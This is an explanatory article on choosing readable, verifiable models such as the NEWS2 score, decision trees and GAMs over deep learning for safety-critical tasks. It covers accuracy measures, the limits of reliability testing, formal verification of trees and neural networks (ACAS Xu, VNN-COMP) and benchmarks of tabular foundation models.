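# Choosing simpler, verifiable methods over deep learning for safety-critical tasks

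## What is a simpler, verifiable method?

A safety-critical task is one in which an error can kill, injure or do comparable harm, such as braking a train, setting the dose of a drug or deciding which patient on a ward a doctor should see first. Engineers who automate part of such a task can often use deep learning, in which a network with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Some choose a simpler method instead, such as a list of rules, a points score or a small decision tree, because people can read the system, or check all of it, before anyone's life depends on it. The main dispute is whether the simpler system is less accurate, and by how much.

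A hospital that wants early warning of patients about to deteriorate could use deep learning or the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which NHS England has endorsed as the standard for its hospitals. The current version, NEWS2, fits on a single chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, looks up between 0 and 3 points for each, and adds 2 if the patient is receiving oxygen. For example, an alert patient breathing room air would score 6 with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a saturation of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review and 7 or more for an emergency one, so this patient needs an urgent review, and anyone can check why by adding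 up the points.

The other option is DeepCARS, a deep network sold by the South Korean company VUNO. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), some of them VUNO employees, describe how it works. It takes four vital signs (blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature) and produces a score from 0 to 100, which is higher for patients at greater risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The hospital in their trial set the alarm at 95. No chart shows how the network turns the four readings into the score. DeepCARS does rank patients better than NEWS, though. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* followed 55,083 patients in four South Korean hospitals and found a ranking accuracy of 0.869 for DeepCARS and 0.767 for NEWS, on a scale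 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The range of methods

A hand-written rule pairs a condition with an action. In NEWS2, for example, a single reading extreme enough to score 3 points, such as a pulse of 40 or below, prompts an urgent review by a ward clinician whatever the total. The rest of NEWS2 is a scorecard, which adds up whole-number points. Logistic regression also adds, but it uses fractional weights that a computer fits to past cases. It then converts the sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). A patient whose sum is −2 has a predicted risk of about 12%, and one whose sum is −1 has a risk of about 27%.

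In logistic regression, every extra breath per minute adds the same amount to the sum. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops that restriction and gives each input its own curve, which people can plot and inspect. The curve for breathing rate might be high at 8 breaths a minute, flat from 12 to 20, and rise steeply above 20. The NEWS2 chart is a crude GAM with steps instead of curves.

A decision tree sends each case through a branching series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an endpoint that holds the prediction. A rule list is a decision tree in which each test either gives a prediction or passes the case on. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm built from Broward County, Florida, data to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The entire model predicts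 arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Gradient boosting starts with one small decision tree, adds a second that corrects the first one's errors, and continues for hundreds or thousands of trees, whose outputs the computer sums. The hospital could also buy a boosted model such as eCART, one of six early warning scores that Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A deep network passes its inputs through successive layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on many tables. The user supplies a new table of past cases with known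 outcomes, plus the case in question, and gets a prediction without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) documents a recent example. All of these methods can be used for the same tasks, and the benchmark in *Beyond IID* (2026) runs eleven methods, from logistic regression through boosted trees to tabular foundation models, on the same 142 datasets.

### Four properties that come apart

People who recommend a "simple" method may mean any of four things. A model is readable, or interpretable, if a person can follow the steps it actually uses to produce an output. It is formally verifiable if someone can prove that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. It is classical if it doesn't use deep learning. It is low in capability if it can do little beyond its task.

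NEWS2 has all four. For example, one can prove that no patient can score above 12 without at least one reading in an extreme, 3-point band. With every 3 removed from the chart, the highest remaining scores are 2 each for breathing, saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and supplemental oxygen, and 0 for consciousness, which add up to 12. This proof covers every possible patient and needs no test cases. The Royal College uses the same arithmetic to argue against alarm systems that react only to single extreme readings, since a patient could score 12 without triggering one.

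Most methods have only some of the four properties. Boosted trees are classical, and each tree is small, but nobody can follow the sum of a thousand of them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) accordingly counts XGBoost, a popular boosting program, as a black box alongside deep networks. So when boosted trees beat a deep network on a benchmark, the result supports classical methods but doesn't show how well readable ones would perform.

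A lookup table can be verifiable without being readable. For example, a table might have five million entries that give a steering command for every combination of rounded sensor readings. A computer could check each entry against a safety limit, but no engineer could read the table and predict how the vehicle will behave. Conversely, an instruction can be easy to understand but impossible to verify. NEWS2 requires a "competent clinical decision-maker" to choose which of two oxygen scales applies to a patient, and no proof can guarantee that they will choose correctly.

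A method can be simple and verifiable and still be wrong. The group that developed the original NEWS took weights from earlier scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. Doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92% in patients with one kind of respiratory failure. The chart gave these patients 3 points for low saturation and 2 for receiving oxygen, a total of 5, even when their saturation was on target. Reviewers worried that staff would give too much oxygen to bring the score down, which is dangerous for such patients. The chart was working as designed, and because its points were visible, the reviewers could trace the problem to one row and added the second oxygen scale.

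Capability is also a separate matter. DeepCARS is an unreadable deep network, but its capability is very low, since it takes in four vital signs and outputs one number. IBM's Deep Blue was classical, relying on search and hand-tuned evaluation, but it was capable enough at chess to beat the world champion in 1997.

Secrecy can also make a model unreadable. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. "Black box" therefore refers both to models too complicated for a person to follow and to models that their owners keep secret.

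### Measuring accuracy

The 0.869 for DeepCARS and 0.767 for NEWS are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two patients who later deteriorated had scores of 7 and 4, and three who stayed well had 5, 2 and 1, there are six pairs to compare. The 7 is higher than all three scores of the patients who stayed well, while the 4 is higher than the 2 and the 1 but lower than the 5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Edelson and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.83 for NEWS and 0.895 for eCART across 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System.

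Such figures are comparable only within a study, because the outcomes differ between studies. NEWS has an AUROC of 0.767 for cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care in the South Korean study, 0.829 for ward deaths and transfers at Yale, and 0.902 for deaths within 24 hours in the Danish study *Complex models, marginal benefits*.

A higher AUROC does not translate directly into more patients helped, either. In the Danish data, a boosted model reached an AUROC of 0.932 but made at most 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients than NEWS. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study, and *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports a gain of 1.9 per 10,000 overall, but 78.1 per 10,000 among patients whose NEWS was already 7 or more. At Yale, the gain was fewer alarms. With its threshold set to match a NEWS of 5, eCART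 flagged 41,540 fewer hospital stays than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but would harm calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. Among 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 have the event. If 40 do, the model understates the risk by half, however well it ranks patients. A scorecard produces points, which someone must then convert to risks. The Royal College reports 30-day death rates for 2,003 patients with sepsis: 5.5% for those who arrived with a score of 0–4, 11.3% for 5–6, 13.3% for 7–8 and 27.6% for 9 or more. The patient with a total of 6 would thus face a risk of roughly 11%, provided that he has sepsis and resembles those 2,003 people.

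Any of these measures can overstate a model's performance if the test cases are too much like the training cases. Suppose a hospital group has records of 10,000 admissions, 400 a year from each of five hospitals over five years. In a random split, the analysts hold out 2,000 admissions at random, so every hospital and year appears in both the training and test data. In a temporal split, they train on the first four years and test on the fifth. In a grouped split, they train on four hospitals and test on the other.

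The right way to split the data for testing depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* describes two analysts who share a table of card transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. The other wants to block fraud as it happens. A random split would overstate his model's accuracy, because the model can learn patterns from the period it is supposed to predict. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere needs the result from a grouped split, since performance can differ greatly between sites. Across the seven Yale campuses, the AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 to 0.870, a wider spread than the overall gap between NEWS and eCART.

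### Rudin's argument

The modern debate starts from a 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who argued against the habit of training a black box first and explaining it later. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of a black box's output, made after training. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a given prediction. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) makes the same distinction between such tools and models whose logic people can inspect directly.

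Rudin first claims that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the black box. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so the two must differ somewhere. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also mislead when its predictions closely match the black box's. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so race can help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS works, but she does not say that COMPAS is fair.

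Some methods fall between the two approaches. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a method that computes each input's contribution as part of the prediction, so it needs no separate explainer. However, the contributions don't show how the method retrieved similar past cases, fitted its coefficients and rescaled the result, so a reader has to take those steps on trust.

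Rudin's second claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns represent things a person understands. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors significantly improved the predictions. She also reports that the three-rule list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

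That last comparison bears less on deep learning than its fame suggests, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and no standard learning algorithm produced it. The tie shows that secrecy and more than 130 inputs did not make COMPAS more accurate. More inputs also create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, against 3% of forms with three. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains for images, and she points to deep networks that are still partly readable because they classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) agrees with her that readable models should be the first choice for high-stakes clinical uses, but warns that the classical ones oversimplify when inputs interact in complex ways.

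Rudin draws on the two claims to suggest a possible rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions (those that seriously affect a person's health, liberty or livelihood) if an interpretable model performs equally well. On the figures above, the rule would not stop the hospital from buying DeepCARS, because NEWS ranks patients less accurately. But the points in NEWS are based partly on clinical opinion. A fairer test would use the best interpretable model that could be fitted to the same patients' data, and the South Korean comparison did not include one. Rudin's weaker proposal would address that gap by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and so to build one first.

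## What can be proved about a simple system, and about a deep network?

If a hospital tests an early warning system on the records of 300 patients who deteriorated and the system misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be almost 1%. When the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the upper confidence limit by setting this chance equal to a chosen level and solving for *p*. At the usual 5% level, the limit is about 3/*n*, which drug-safety staff know as the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they need the rule because a trial in which nobody suffers a certain side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it. If none of 1,500 patients suffers the side effect, the risk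 could still be 1 in 500.

Some safety-critical tasks have much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. By the 3/*n* bound, showing this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years. A single failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would create a new version with no operating record. The target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

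### Why testing is not enough

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked for ways around the problem and found none that worked for fast control systems. One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program they examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would reduce the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. But testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

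Another approach is to have three teams write the same program and let a computer take the majority vote, but the teams tend to go wrong on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, two of the three would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that measuring how often good versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

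They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Their argument therefore applies much less to a system that makes a few slow decisions than to flight controls and brakes.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how confident a tester should be. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of lasting 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of lasting 9,000 more is 10%. A developer's track record doesn't add much. If all eight of a developer's projects have met their target, the same reasoning gives the ninth a 90% chance. Anyone who is confident of a one-in-a-billion failure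 rate must have other grounds, such as a simple design, which Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

Engineers can often test a physical structure at an extreme and trust it at anything less, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can give the right answer for 30 and 40 and the wrong one for 35. Engineers can instead check every case, which is easy if a system treats many inputs alike. NEWS2 divides each measurement into a few bands, and there are only 12,000 combinations of bands for patients on its main oxygen scale. A laptop could check them all in less than a second, which would prove whether the program handles every combination correctly.

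### Checking a small tree or a GAM

A decision tree also gives the same output for every case that reaches the same leaf (endpoint). Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for each input variable. To prove a safety property, a computer lists the boxes and looks for the worst case in each.

For example, suppose a warehouse cart travels at up to 10 metres per second, and a sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to 100 metres. The brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, so at speed *v* it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. A decision tree with five leaves chooses whether to continue at the same speed or brake. The property to prove is that the tree never outputs "continue" when the obstacle is closer than *v*²/4 metres.

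| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Output | Least room (m) | Most room needed (m) | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Under 2 | Continue | 0 | 1 | No |
| Under 20 | 2 or more | Brake | – | – | Yes |
| 20 or more | Under 6 | Continue | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| 20 to 40 | 6 or more | Brake | – | – | Yes |
| 40 or more | 6 or more | Continue | 40 | 25 | Yes |

The check fails on one leaf. A cart that is half a metre from a wall and moving at 1.9 metres per second would keep going, although it needs 0.9 metres to stop. Only about 1 in 1,500 combinations of speed and distance break the rule, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about half the time. A designer can repair the tree by adding a test that brakes whenever the distance is under 1 metre. The faulty leaf then covers only distances from 1 to 20 metres, where a cart moving at less than 2 metres per second always has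 room to stop, and the property holds everywhere.

The work of verifying a decision tree grows only in proportion to the tree's size. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a linear-time method for the related problem of finding how much an input must change before a single tree gives a different answer.

A GAM allows a different kind of proof. Doctors might require that a patient's predicted risk never falls as their breathing rate climbs above 20. A GAM adds up one curve per input, so changing the breathing rate changes only one term in the sum. The property therefore holds for every patient if that curve never slopes downwards above 20. If the curve has steps, a computer can check this by comparing each step with the next.

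Designers can also build the property into the model. Suppose the fitted curve adds 0.9 for rates of 21–24, based on 300 patients, and 0.7 for 25–30, based on 100 patients. The dip is probably noise. The fitting program can replace both steps with their weighted average, (300 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.7)/400 = 0.85, and repeat this until no step is lower than the one before. The guarantee becomes harder to check if the designer adds terms that combine two inputs, because the computer must then also check the grid for each pair.

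In both cases, an earlier design choice makes the proof easy. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler state a general principle for aircraft computers that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

### Why large ensembles and networks are hard

A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees, and the sum is much harder to verify than any single tree. Suppose one tree adds 2 points when the breathing rate is above 24, and another adds 2 points when it is below 20. Adding the maximum of each tree gives 4, but the true maximum is 2, because no patient's breathing rate can be both above 24 and below 20. To find the true worst case, a verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and rule out those that no input can reach. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

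Chen and colleagues turn this into a problem about graphs. They draw a point for every leaf and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. A fully connected group with one leaf per tree is therefore a combination that a real input can reach. The verifier searches for the group with the worst total. This search problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a similar search through the feasible combinations of paths.

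In practice, useful guarantees are still possible for large ensembles. The method of Chen and colleagues can stop early and still return a guaranteed bound. On models trained on ten datasets, it ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method and gave tight bounds for boosted models with hundreds of deep trees. But anyone who chooses boosted trees because they are classical loses the easy proofs that a single tree offers and faces the same kind of difficulty as with a deep network.

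Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU units. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or 0 otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and standard methods can verify it exactly. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* patterns. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or 8^100, the same as the number of combinations in the ensemble above.

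A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a famous hard problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose whether each letter is true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. A ReLU unit can compute 1 minus the number of true parts in a clause, with a floor of 0, so it outputs 1 only if the clause fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks built on this idea, with extra units that reject any input other than 0 or 1. Such a network can reach a certain output exactly when the clauses have a solution.

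### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current verifiers avoid checking most of the on-off patterns one by one by working with ranges of values. For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two ReLU units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The task is to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier first passes the input range through the network. Each unit must lie between 0 and 1, so the total must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, since it allows both units to reach 1 at once. That can't happen, because one reaches 1 only when *x* = 1 and the other only when *x* = −1.

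The verifier then branches, splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, the first unit equals *x* and the second is 0, so the total is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the second equals −*x*, so the total is again at most 1. Both totals are below 1.5, so the property holds for every *x* in the range. In a larger network, the verifier drops each case as soon as its bound proves the property and splits only the cases that remain. At worst it has to check every on-off pattern, but it usually stops far earlier.

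Better bounds reduce the need for branching. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and max(0, −*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out, which proves without branching that the two functions sum to at most 1. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, carries lines like these through many layers, adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, and branches where the bounds are still too loose.

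The competition included a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so branching doesn't explain the whole gap, but the result gives an idea of how much simple bounds can prove.

### ACAS Xu

In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers replaced a checkable table with neural networks. The developers had computed the table offline by solving an optimisation problem that balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. The table maps sensor measurements to one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that it took up over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified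 aircraft hardware.

The developers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. They can sometimes outperform the table because they respond smoothly between its grid points.

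A computer could have checked every entry in the table, but the networks accept any value in a continuous range, so their inputs can't be checked one by one. Previous certification efforts had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if a system passed every one, its failure rate could still be as high as two per million encounters under the 3/*n* bound.

Reluplex was the first tool to prove substantial properties of these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the others were often already fixed as on or off. Reluplex solved all eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose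 solvers solved three.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that a certifier would care about. They proved that none of the 42 networks they tested outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within specified ranges of speed and distance. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

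One of the properties that failed was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-ranked option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. That may well be right, but Reluplex could only show that the networks violated the written property. People had to judge whether the networks or the property was wrong.

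Verifiers have since become much faster. VNN-COMP 2026 posed the same ten properties as 186 separate questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. A new set of 50 questions tested whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks are monotone, the property that a GAM can have by construction, and the tools found counterexamples to all 50.

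### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which research teams run their tools on the same questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in total. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives the results of one tool, α,β-CROWN, on six of the sets.

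| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | The drone stays stable within a region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robust, monotone or within an expected range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
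| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts aren't success rates for typical networks, partly because the people who set the transformer and CIFAR-100 questions removed the easy ones beforehand. A network's size is also a poor guide to how much the tools proved about it. Each question about VGG16 concerns one photograph and images that differ very slightly from it, so a proof doesn't carry over to other photographs. The questions about the drone controller and ACAS Xu cover whole regions of flight, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but these networks have at most six inputs. No tool has proved anything comparably broad about a large image classifier. Even writing down such a property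 would be difficult, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

Designers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, in keeping with Johnson and Butler's principle. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks. One of them correctly classifies 84% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. When the same design was trained for changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Training for provability lowered accuracy here, a drawback that critics more often attribute to simple models.

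A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but the question-setters had removed most of the false properties, so the test would rarely expose a tool that reported proofs too readily. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

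Rounding is another weakness, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running it rounds every result. When the network only just satisfies or violates a property, the verifier's result can differ from what the network does when it runs. In 2026 the organisers settled such cases by running each counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that a borderline case might come out differently in another. A tree that compares a sensor reading with a threshold is much less exposed to rounding errors, because it has no long chain of arithmetic in which they could build up.

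### The specification gap

All of these proofs, for trees and networks alike, cover only the stated property and the stated range of inputs. Suppose the repaired warehouse cart's computer makes ten decisions per second, and the cart is 1 metre from a wall and moving at 1.99 metres per second. It needs 0.99 metres to stop, so the tree outputs "continue", as the proven property allows. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 0.8 metres from the wall and the tree outputs "brake", but the cart still needs 0.99 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

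The proof was correct, but the property it proved described a single instant and left out the delay between decisions. Raising the threshold from 1 metre to 1.2 metres would solve this problem, and the same leaf-by-leaf check could confirm it. But if the floor were wet and the brakes half as strong, the cart would need almost 2 metres to stop and would still hit the wall.

Most network proofs have the same limitation because they cover only the network itself. Sasaki (2026), reporting on the sister competition ARCH-COMP, explains that VNN-COMP checks what a network outputs for a given range of inputs, while ARCH-COMP checks how a vehicle or machine behaves over time with the network in control. The second kind of proof would have caught the cart's delay if someone had included the delay in the model of the cart.

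The right property is even harder to state for language. One VNN-COMP set concerns small classifiers that recognise, for instance, when someone is asking a chatbot for medical advice. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The question-setters rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. But even when the property is proved for a box, the next patient's wording may fall outside it, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that converts the sentences.

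Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they considered the set of such problems to be empty. That now looks too pessimistic for the arithmetic of a scorecard or a small decision tree, which a computer can check in full. Their pessimism still holds for whether the scoring rules are the right ones. The original NEWS chart gave misleading points for oxygen, but it would have passed any check of its arithmetic because nobody had written down the requirement it violated.

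## Do simpler models match deep learning on tabular data?

Vital signs, loan histories and machine logs come as tables, with one row per case and one column per measurement. Rudin made her claim about accuracy mainly for this kind of data, so this is where simpler models should be most likely to match deep learning. Whether they do depends on whether "simpler" means classical or readable. Deep networks are now more accurate than boosted trees, which are classical, on most tables of up to about 100,000 rows. On small tables, the best readable models, GAMs, get about 1 to 5 more cases wrong in every 100 than the best deep networks, and at most 2 more than boosted trees.

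### How foundation models overtook boosted trees

For a long time, boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data. *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) found that tree-based models still did better than neural networks on typical tables. The networks of the time were trained from scratch on each table, as boosted trees are.

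A tabular foundation model does most of its learning before it receives a user's data. Its developers generate millions of artificial tables from random formulas, hide some of the outcomes in each table, and train the network to predict them from the rows whose outcomes are visible. The network learns a general procedure for predicting new cases from past ones. When a hospital supplies a real table, the network processes the past cases and the new case together in a single pass to predict the new case's outcome.

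Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe the steps of this pass in one such model, TabICL. The network first encodes each value relative to the rest of its column, so a pulse of 95 can count as high or low depending on the other patients. It then condenses each row into a list of numbers. Next, it compares the new patient's list with those of past patients, which have been combined with their outcomes. A small final network turns the result into a probability.

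The comparison step behaves roughly like a weighted average of past outcomes. Suppose the network compares a new patient with three past patients, giving weights of 0.6 and 0.1 to the two who deteriorated and 0.3 to the one who stayed well. The new patient's risk is then 0.6 + 0.1, or 70%. Anyone could check that sum, but the network computes the weights using millions of parameters, so nobody can follow why the first patient got so much weight.

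The first version of TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, could use only up to 1,000 rows. The second version, which Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, could use up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The same year, Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena, a continually updated leaderboard that ranks models on 51 datasets. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5*, every entry in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

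### Where foundation models still lose

TabArena uses only random splits, and its tables have at most 100,000 training rows. BeyondArena, the benchmark in *Beyond IID*, tests whether the foundation models' lead holds on harder data. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, mostly rejecting duplicates and tables that didn't come from a real prediction task. A random split suits 103 of the kept datasets, a temporal split 21 and a grouped split 18. They have from about 100 to a million training rows.

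The eleven models are one linear model, five tree ensembles, two neural networks trained from scratch on each dataset, and three foundation models. The researchers ran the foundation models with their default settings. For each of the other eight models, they tried 25 settings on every dataset and also combined the resulting versions into an ensemble.

Foundation models did significantly better than everything else on 50% of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best rival on another 20%. Conventional models clearly won on the remaining 30% (42 datasets). The researchers ranked 28 entries on each dataset and modelled how the rank of the best foundation model varied with the dataset's properties. It ranked 8.0 places worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and 5.9 places worse on grouped splits. No other property had a significant effect. Temporal splits had no effect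 once the researchers allowed for size. They had looked like a weakness because 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, against 8% of the others.

In BeyondArena, when foundation models lose, another deep network usually wins. RealMLP, a conventional network, had the best average rank on temporal, grouped and large tables. Boosted trees led only on tables that have a column with more than 50 categories. The results therefore support classical methods less than the foundation models' losses alone might suggest.

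BeyondArena rates models by Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. It assigns XGBoost with default settings a rating of 1,000. It also reports improvability, which is how much switching to the best model for each dataset would reduce the error on average. The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability | Training time | Prediction time |
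|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | Conventional network | 1283 | 10.3% | 1,317 | 14.5 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1224 | 9.6% | 25 | 2.4 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | Boosted trees | 1208 | 12.4% | 426 | 1.1 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1205 | 9.8% | 11 | 2.4 |
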